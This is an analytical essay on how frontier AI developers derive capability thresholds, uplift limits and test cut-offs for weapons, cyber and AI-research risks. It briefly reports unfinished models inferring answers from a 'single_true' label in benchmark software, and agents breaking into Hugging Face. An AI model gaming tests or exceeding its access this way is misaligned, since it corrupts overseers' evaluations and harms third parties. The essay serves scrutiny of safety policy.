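This is Anthropic's most specific misuse threshold, and it comes with a reason for its position. If a shortage of experts is what stops people from making novel weapons, a model that replaces the experts removes the obstacle. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is production or testing can argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. But the policy gives no evidence that a shortage of experts is the obstacle, and in February Anthropic had acknowledged that experts disagree about practical know-how, which is directly relevant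 to whether a model could replace a specialist.

The rewording also made the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. The threshold now includes weapons that would do harm "comparable" to COVID-19, not only harm "far beyond" it. But the model must now be able to replace a top specialist across a whole project, whereas before it only had to help significantly. The combined effect on any particular model is unclear.

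In the changelog, Anthropic explains the revision only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". This may well be true. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that it hadn't yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI assistance would matter most for novel weapons, so it set a threshold before doing the analysis that should have produced one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes a section to the new threshold. The policy itself contains no estimate that changed between February and May, so readers can't work out from it how far the threshold should have moved.

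In February, Anthropic described the likelihood of a catastrophe from novel weapons without giving a number. It wrote that such a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its release. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Suppose the event would kill ten million people. If each of the three steps has a 10% chance, the sequence has a one-in-1,000 chance and the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. If each has a 1% chance, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance and the expected toll is ten. Both estimates fit Anthropic's description, but they would justify very different thresholds.

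In February, Anthropic hadn't extended its strongest filters to all the uses that might assist novel weapons, because blocking them could slow useful research in the life sciences. It wasn't clear to Anthropic that any way of reaching very low risk would do society more good than harm, so it was prepared to consider accepting a higher risk, though it didn't say how much higher. Under the July policy, it plans to cover the most likely routes to novel weapons with protections at least as strong as those for known weapons.

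### The missing cyber threshold and other admissions

Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the policy's list of thresholds, though it studies them and its threat intelligence staff monitor how people use its models to carry them out. The February report lists Anthropic's criteria for choosing priority threats: high expected damage, a clear role for AI, scenarios that are plausible in light of history, and other factors, such as whether early warning is likely.

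The report's chapters on weapons suggest how well cyberattacks meet these criteria. Anthropic writes that defenders can protect against cyberattacks in ways they can't against pathogens, and that it struggles to imagine AI countermeasures outweighing the AI risk in biology. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since a software company can patch a flaw in days, but it only compares the two threats and doesn't estimate the damage from cyberattacks. OpenAI has since concluded that one of its models crossed its highest cyber tier, so the two companies have made opposite decisions about whether cyberattacks need a threshold.

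Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will be enough. Instead, it expects developers to make a strong case for safety. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good case, and prefers to address this by having third parties judge the arguments.

The changelog has an older admission of the same kind. Anthropic set its 2023 self-replication threshold partly in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. A year later, it decided that this level of ability didn't call for stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a prompt for further testing. Anthropic didn't acknowledge that the original threshold was a placeholder until after it had dropped it.

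Outside reviewers could check what the public can't see, but the policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Redacting a chapter on weapons therefore doesn't trigger a review by itself. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for a review.

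### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework begins with a definition of severe harm: an outcome that kills or gravely injures people by the thousand, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives an area of capability its own tiers only if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

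These conditions explain why biology and cybersecurity have tiers, but OpenAI uses a looser rule to place each tier. High is for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical is for those that create a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI also gives a short reason for each tier.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High tier covers helping novices create known threats. OpenAI's reason is that terrorist attacks by groups without state backing would become more likely and more frequent. A model reaches the Critical tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities place in their most serious class. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without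 human help. OpenAI's reason for this tier is that such a pathogen could kill millions of people and that society has few safeguards against it.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI worries that a larger volume of attacks would upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A single person or group with such a model could attack military or industrial systems and cause a catastrophe.

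These reasons describe what would go wrong if attackers had the ability in question. They don't establish that lesser abilities are tolerable, which a derivation would have to do. For example, OpenAI's High tier in chemistry covers help with any "known" chemical threat. In 1995, a well-funded group with trained chemists attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas and killed fewer than 20 people. A similar attack by a novice would be mass murder, but it would still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI may have reasoned that such attacks would become frequent enough to add up to severe harm, or that the worst of them would be much deadlier. Either argument would be sensible, but they imply different thresholds.

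OpenAI writes in its framework that it maintains a threat model for each subject, which it uses to identify specific severe harms and set the corresponding capability thresholds, and that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each model. OpenAI thus in effect claims that its tiers have at least a partial derivation. It hasn't published the threat models, so outsiders can't tell whether they include numbers of attackers and probabilities of success or only describe scenarios in more detail.

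OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, which gives it an opportunity to show more of its reasoning. It announced the rewrite in August 2026. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described two warnings: the early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, and an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, most of the framework's text dated from December 2023, and OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

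Two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical under the existing framework, the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the tier as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing every step. The framework's wording is stricter, since it mentions flaws of all severities and critical systems and rules out any human intervention. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience. But nobody outside the company knows how much harm the original wording stood for, so outsiders can't tell whether the simpler wording sets the same threshold.

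OpenAI has also begun to use a model as a threshold, much as Anthropic uses Opus 4. It now requires a new form of monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its model Sol. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a practical reason to include a safety margin when deriving a threshold, since a safeguard that starts at the threshold offers no protection if the developer mistakenly places a model below it.

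### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its tiers critical capability levels. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, describes how the company identifies them. Its staff analyse the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define each level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Of the three companies' methods, this comes closest to a procedure for deriving a threshold. The analyst starts from a severe harm and works back to the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to it. However, the method leaves out probability. A model with quite modest abilities might be able to contribute to a severe harm, so the analyst has to decide how likely the harm must be before a pathway counts.

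The first version also gave a rationale for each level. For amateurs seeking biological weapons, the rationale was that non-experts can't get hold of or use many dangerous agents because they don't know which ones would do harm, or how to acquire and misuse them. A model that supplied this knowledge could make society considerably more vulnerable. Like Anthropic's argument about scarce specialists, this rationale identifies an obstacle and places the threshold where a model would remove it.

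In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind redefined its misuse levels in terms of risk. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift "in reference scenarios" to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber level uses the same phrase about harm for uplift with high-impact cyberattacks.

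"Expected harm" is a term from risk modelling, and in principle using it ties the tier more closely to harm than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has written. It also means that Google DeepMind can't decide whether a model has reached the tier from its abilities alone, because someone has to estimate the harm with and without the model. The framework mentions the reference scenarios but doesn't describe them.

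The wording of the levels includes no number of deaths or dollars for "severe scale", and the phrase can be read in at least two ways. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, so the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The model has reached the level if "severe" describes the size of the attack. If "severe" describes the expected harm and means thousands of deaths a year, the model would have to be at least ten times as dangerous to reach it.

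The same rewrite removed the numerical threshold from the cyber level. In the February 2025 version, a model reached that level when it cut the overall cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. An outsider could at least try to measure that reduction, though Google DeepMind hadn't derived the factor from any amount of damage. The new wording refers to the harm that matters but gives nothing to measure.

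When Google DeepMind announced the September changes, it wrote that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also said it would explicitly determine whether risks are acceptable and, before releasing a model that had reached a critical level, would review detailed analyses showing that it had reduced those risks to manageable levels. As with OpenAI's threat models, these are commitments to carry out the missing step, and they leave "manageable" undefined.

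### Three baselines

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold refers to the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If, for example, novices completed a dangerous task 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 2% with the best models of 2023, and 6% with a new model, the uplift would be 6× on OpenAI's baseline and 3× on Anthropic's. A company with a limit of 4× would then need stronger safeguards on OpenAI's baseline but not on Anthropic's.

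Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is similar for most purposes to OpenAI's, which is the technology available in 2021. OpenAI's includes a little generative AI, because developers could already use GPT-3, an early language model, in 2021. The difference will also grow, because OpenAI's baseline holds all technology at its 2021 level, including laboratory equipment and search engines, while Google DeepMind's allows other technology to keep improving. If ordering custom DNA becomes cheaper, for example, only Google DeepMind's baseline rises. OpenAI will then count some progress unrelated to language models as uplift, unless its testers are careful to separate the two.

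The policy gives no baseline for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold. In the February report, Anthropic describes the danger as help that goes well beyond what is "currently available on the public internet", so the baseline can change over time. As AI-written guides and openly available models spread, the internet of 2026 offers a novice more than the internet of 2023 did, and a new model adds less to it. If the whole industry's models improve together, the uplift that counts towards the novel-weapons threshold therefore keeps growing, while the uplift that counts towards the known-weapons threshold may not.

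A fixed baseline keeps small increases from being absorbed into the baseline itself. But none of the three companies justifies its date in terms of risk, for example by arguing that the world of 2021 or 2023 was acceptably safe from biological attack. The British regulator did argue that the existing rate of air accidents was acceptable. Without such an argument, an uplift over 2021 measures how far technology has advanced but doesn't establish how much further would be too far.

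Competitors can also affect what a company decides after it has measured a model against a fixed baseline. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but only if it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The amount of risk each company accepts therefore depends partly on its rivals, and a derivation would have to include an assumption about how they will act.

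### Which links are public

The table marks each link of a derivation as published if outsiders can read its substance, asserted if the company only mentions it or gives a conclusion without showing how it got there, and absent if it appears in neither the framework nor the reports discussed above. A threshold counts as published if its wording is public, even if the company doesn't explain why it set the threshold at that level. The last column records only whether test cut-offs are public, not whether they are well founded.

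| Thresholds | Acceptable harm | Threat model | Risk model | Capability threshold | Test cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Asserted: "very low" risk, benefits exceed costs | Mostly published, with redactions | Asserted: rough estimates made at times, none printed | Published | Some published |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Asserted: "low" risk, benefits exceed costs | Published in outline | Asserted: chain of events judged "highly unlikely" | Published | Some published |
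| Anthropic, cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Absent | No threshold |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Severity published, probability absent | Asserted: kept internally | Absent | Published | Asserted: the framework refers to them |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Severity published, probability absent | Asserted: kept internally | Absent | Published | Asserted: the framework refers to them |
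| Google DeepMind, weapons | Asserted: "severe scale", "manageable" risk | Asserted: "reference scenarios" | Asserted: "expected harm" | Published | Asserted: the framework refers to them |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Asserted: "severe scale", "manageable" risk | Asserted: high-impact attacks | Asserted: "expected harm" | Published | Asserted: the framework refers to them |

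## Where do the uplift multiples and test cut-offs come from?

Most of the numbers are in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and few of the numbers are explained. Two of the most specific are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which treated an uplift of up to 2.8× as acceptable and one of 5× or more as a significant added risk.

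### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten outside participants and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group averaged 25% of the marks, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. All participants made critical errors.

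Anthropic justifies its limits only by citing a "threat analysis". According to that analysis, an uplift of at least 5×, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels". Anthropic doesn't state how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, or how many deaths it would accept. The risk from a given uplift depends on the baseline rate of attacks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the limits without this information.

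Anthropic may well have calculated the multiples. Elsewhere in the card, it writes that it estimates success rates for the whole process with and without an AI model, and that it uses "a probabilistic model" for its best guess at how test results carry over to the real world. It would also be strange to pick 2.8 by instinct. Anthropic describes written planning as a much weaker proxy than a realistic scenario, but says it adopted a "similar" limit to be conservative. This suggests that it took the multiples from an analysis of something closer to a real attack. Anthropic may therefore have based the limits on an estimate of harm that it has kept private.

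The 5× upper limit may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible marks, but if they stop at 100%, the highest uplift any model could have achieved was 4×.

The "raw uplift" of 0.8 doesn't settle the matter. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the group with Claude would have had to score 105% to reach it. A gain of 80 points equals an uplift of 5× only if the control group scores 20% and the assisted group scores 100%. Anthropic may have expected a control score of about 20%, in which case its upper limit was a perfect score on the plan. This is a guess, but it shows that a multiple can come from the marking scale rather than from a level of harm.

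A plan's marks also don't measure its chance of success. A plan that earns 63% of the marks but gets one essential step wrong produces no weapon, and every plan in this trial had critical failures. The 2.53× uplift in marks could therefore mean no increase in successful attacks or a very large one, depending on which errors the model helped people avoid. The multiple also depends on the rubric. Deloitte updated its rubric after an earlier trial, and Anthropic now reports an uplift of 1.53× for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new marking. A limit of 2.8× would have to change with the rubric to represent the same risk.

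### What eight to ten people can show

With groups this small, the difference between 2.53× and 2.8× could easily be due to chance. The limit of 2.8× corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored 27 points lower, the control average would have fallen to 22% and the uplift would have risen to almost 2.9×.

Anthropic reports the control and Opus 4 averages with a margin of ±13 points but doesn't define that margin. On the most favourable reading, it is the spread among individual participants. With nine people per group, the true uplift from Opus 4 could then plausibly be between about 1.8× and 3.6×. If it is instead a 95% margin of error on each average, the range is roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. On the favourable reading, Anthropic would have needed more than 80 people per group to be reasonably sure that a measured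 2.53× meant a true uplift below 2.8×.

A small trial can still clear a model that falls well short of the limit. On the same reading, the range for Sonnet 4 ends at about 2.5×. This fits what Anthropic decided: it judged that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for known weapons and that the result for Opus 4 was too close to rule it out. (The people testing Sonnet 4 had an earlier version that was probably less capable, so its uplift may be an underestimate.)

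Anthropic's trial was flawed but unusual. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention one that Meta ran for its earlier model Llama 3. Anthropic published a limit, a result and a margin, so critics can redo the calculation, which they can't do when a company runs no trial or reports only that it found no significant uplift.

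### Comparing models with experts

Developers more often set cut-offs by asking experts to take the same test as the model. The reasoning is that if a model can match an expert, a novice who uses it might be able to do things that previously required expertise. But developers still have to choose which experts to use and how well the model must score compared with them.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different cut-offs on the same test. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and gave them to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic used that average as its cut-off. OpenAI used the score that 80% of experts fall below, which it put at 31%. Neither company explains why the risk becomes too high when a model matches an average expert, or a very good one.

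The table gives the main published cut-offs for biology, with 2025 results for Claude Opus 4 and results for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For the first four OpenAI tests, the figure in brackets counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Cut-off | Stated basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, virology questions | 22.1% | Average of 36 experts | Above |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | None | 83% and 72% |
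| Anthropic, weapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | None for the figure of 27 | 17 |
| OpenAI, virology questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 56% (63%) |
| OpenAI, published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41% (45%) |
| OpenAI, hands-on knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63% (90%) |
| OpenAI, unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48% (63%) |
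| OpenAI, protein function | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| OpenAI, virus–host interactions | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |

OpenAI's first four tests connect to a threat model. OpenAI hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially the kind people pick up by doing the work, so it tests whether models can supply them. But the threat model doesn't determine the cut-offs, because OpenAI could have accepted the same account of what holds novices back and chosen the 50th or 95th percentile instead of the 80th. The result also depends on which experts took part. With only 12 experts, two or three people's scores determine the 80th percentile, so the published figure of 36.4% looks more exact than it is.

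How a company counts refusals can also determine whether a model exceeds a cut-off. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, which is below the cut-off, and refused many of the rest. OpenAI cautiously counted those refusals as successes, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This raised the score to 90%, so Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs for the High tier instead of two.

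For the Critical tier, OpenAI uses harmless stand-ins to test whether models could help to design new pathogens. It says that setting a cut-off for its new tests "is difficult". For the protein and virus–host tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The survey gives readers a source to assess, which Anthropic doesn't provide for its 50% and 80% figures. But OpenAI doesn't report what it asked the experts or how far their answers differed. If half had said 0.4 and half 0.8, for example, averaging their answers would give a cut-off of 0.6 that none of them had proposed.

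A carefully chosen cut-off doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI consulted 20 experts about its 30% cut-off for a test in which models had to pick which one of five proteins would bind to a target. It has since retired the test. The models weren't supposed to know how many of the five were right, but some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models worked it out from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true".

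The framework gives these cut-offs a limited role. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds", and its Safety Advisory Group makes a holistic judgement on all the evidence and can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. A cut-off that only triggers a closer look doesn't need as firm a basis as one that decides a release. But a weak basis becomes a problem when models pass most of the cut-offs and the closer look is inconclusive.

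### Google DeepMind's alarms

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to go off before a model reaches a critical capability level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that an alert may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, but gives no scores. Google DeepMind may move a threshold after an alert if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, or if rapid progress has made the safety buffer too small.

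A company can have good reasons for moving an alert threshold that models reach too early, but an outsider would want to know the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. Google DeepMind's assessments of biological and chemical weapons risk show how hard these can be to trace. Its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for these weapons. The company at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it hadn't. It then revised its framework. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it reported that its next model had not reached the alert threshold under the new version, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

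On the published tests, Gemini 3 Pro was no worse at biology than Deep Think. It did notably better on questions about cloning DNA, and its score on SecureBio's virology questions wasn't significantly different. So the alert stopped because the definition had changed. The new definition, which refers to expected harm, may be better. Google DeepMind's testers found that the model mostly saved people time and left out details they would need. Even so, readers can't judge the recalibration without seeing the two alert thresholds and the estimates that connect them to harm.

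Google DeepMind used published research, case studies and expert surveys to estimate the expected harm from different weapons scenarios. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them to decide which scenarios to study first and to indicate how much harm a model might add.

Its work on cyberattacks goes further. The company reviewed more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, each with one or two specialists, who estimated what every stage had cost the attackers and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate. It then built a set of hacking challenges to estimate how far a model would cut those costs. This work provides a substantial part of a risk model and gives the test a clear purpose, but it doesn't establish how large a cost reduction would lead to unacceptable damage.

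Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set and none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had set off the cyber alert but hadn't reached the critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the company came to the same conclusion about the next version.

### Exact numbers at xAI and Magic

Two smaller developers put exact scores into their policies. In 2025, xAI adopted a limit of 5% on answering restricted questions. How much protection this gives depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who rephrased a question 14 times would have an about even chance of getting one, and after 50 attempts the chance would be above 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a limit derived from a threat model would still have to account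 for attackers who keep trying, like the novices in Anthropic's threat model.

In the same policy, xAI required its models to have a lie rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs when pressured to. This limit is easy to check but hard to defend, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and readers can't tell from the figure how much damage those lies would do or why a 40% limit would have been too strict.

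Magic, a company that makes AI for programmers, promised in 2024 to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. The score has no direct connection with weapons, but general programming skill is a reasonable early sign that a model is becoming capable in other ways, and Magic used the score only to decide when to start more serious testing. However, LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep adding problems, so 50% doesn't represent a fixed level of skill or danger.

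Anyone can check whether a model has passed an exact cut-off score, which is an advantage over wording like "significantly help". But being exact doesn't make the number better founded. Readers can see that someone will have to use judgement to apply a vague tier, but they may miss the judgement that went into choosing an exact score.

### When models pass the tests

Many cut-offs no longer distinguish between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the virologists' average when Anthropic released it under its weaker set of safeguards. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests for biology because models may have reached the highest level those tests can measure.

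Ho and Berg found the same pattern when they examined the biological tests used by eight developers in June 2025. Most public question sets had gone from too hard for models to too easy within about two years. They argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard. The developers' private tests might be better, but the developers described them in too little detail for anyone to tell. Security explains some of that secrecy, but publishing the range of possible scores in a trial would give a terrorist very little help.

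As the tests become less useful, developers have begun to base their decisions on whether they can still show that a model is safe. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's measured uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× that Anthropic had called acceptable, so a simple reading of the limit would have allowed its release with existing safeguards. But on one of the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83%, above the 80% that was supposed to show that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic followed neither number and applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

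According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company saw after Sonnet 3.7 that a future model would soon be near the threshold, and it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had proved the need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use. It also found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has reached it. Some of the outside experts who tested Opus 4 reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic called the added protection provisional and kept the option of returning to the weaker safeguards.

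Ho and Berg reviewed that decision and largely agreed with it, even though they didn't think the tests gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. These positions are compatible, because it makes sense to adopt safeguards that may prove unnecessary when a test can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one and a mistake could kill a great many people. Ho and Berg also took seriously the objection that paper tests miss physical skills and access to equipment, and concluded that answering it would require laboratory trials.

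A company that acts on risks it can't rule out still has to decide how sure it must be to rule them out. If Anthropic needed only to think it more likely than not that the true uplift was below 2.8×, Opus 4 would probably have passed. If it needed to be 95% sure, a trial of nine people per group would have cleared only models with a measured uplift of about 2× or less. Anthropic doesn't state the confidence it requires. Google DeepMind has a formal category for models that it can't rule out and adds a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests, but it doesn't put a figure on the margin.

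### Astra and the Critical tier

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a similar "cannot rule out" decision about Astra. It had made the decision only the night before, based on expert opinion and test results a few days old. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards and ran further tests, which led it to confirm the Critical designation.

No cut-off settled the question. OpenAI had already dropped the two tests it used for the High cyber tier because models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because, in one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did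 much better on this version than OpenAI's previous best model, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

The more persuasive evidence came from trials on real software, which bear directly on the tier's wording and don't depend on a score. Experts supervised the trials but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to gain control of a hardened operating system.

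It still leaves room for doubt, since the tier requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, or wholly new attack strategies. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges against real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the tier could have used those results to argue that the model fell short. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though this took time and money.

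Other developers would struggle to copy that decision because they would have to decide for themselves how many systems count as "many". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks "can be challenging", even though every member company has named advanced cyber attacks as a key risk.

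### Claude Mythos and the reviewers

It is harder to judge that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons, so the open question is whether they have reached its threshold for novel weapons. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and much more capable model than Opus 4, couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon.

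Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model had probably not reached the threshold, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had established this. The decision depended mostly on the opinions of a small panel of experts, possibly fewer than ten, three of whom assessed chemical weapons, so replacing one or two members might have changed the outcome, much as one participant could have moved the uplift figure for Opus 4.

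The reviewers also thought one of the automated tests might underestimate the model. People attempting a biological design task had two to three hours, while Mythos had a limited amount of computing and text. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A model that falls below a cut-off under those conditions might exceed it with more resources, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

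Their main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, even though it had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos to study other risks. They asked Anthropic to let a third party see the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish a verdict, as SecureBio had already done for one of the company's Risk Reports.

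## Can thresholds for automated AI research be traced to a harm?

The companies' policies give their most explicit numbers in the thresholds for models that can do AI research. The worry behind these thresholds is that faster AI progress would make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic writes that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy, "and more", develop very quickly. The thresholds don't describe an attacker, a weapon or an accident, so a developer has no single kind of event to count and can't multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success.

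### Counting researchers and years

Anthropic will treat its threshold as met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning "within a factor of 5". In the other, AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The new rate has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

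Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly gain because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, developers normally train with 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold yearly gain in "effective scale". Doubling the rate would raise that to 81-fold (9 × 9).

A model reaches OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the Critical tier if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks,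 which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, has an acceleration level for a model whose use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The level does not define this acceleration numerically.

### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It reasoned that models able to significantly advance AI development could cause rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaced its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Such models might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

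In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress, at the pace of early 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. It showed how it had estimated that pace:

- 4.2× a year from more computing power
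- 2.8× a year from more efficient algorithms
- 3× a year from improvements made after training

Multiplied together, these give about 35× a year, or roughly 1,000× over two years (35 squared). Anthropic cited sources for the first two figures and labelled the 3× an "informal estimate", so a reader can substitute another value. With 2×, the threshold falls to about 550×, and with 4× it rises to about 2,200×. Few numbers in the companies' policies are this easy to rebuild. But the arithmetic only establishes the normal pace of progress, not why a developer needs stronger safeguards once two years of progress happen in one.

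In April 2026 Anthropic revised how it measured the threshold, describing the revisions as mostly clarifications. By the end of that month it was comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, instead of with progress in 2018–2024. This comparison is closer to Anthropic's concern because it isolates the effect of AI. It is also much harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to estimate how fast Anthropic's research would have gone if its staff hadn't used its models.

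In July 2026 Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past rate. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of research, but AI tools double it, so progress continues at its old speed. Under the April wording this could have counted as a doubling. Anthropic decided that it shouldn't, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway progress. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

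That is a real reason, and more than Anthropic gave for rewording its novel-weapons threshold. Still, people could lose track of research done mostly by AI systems even if the overall pace stays the same.

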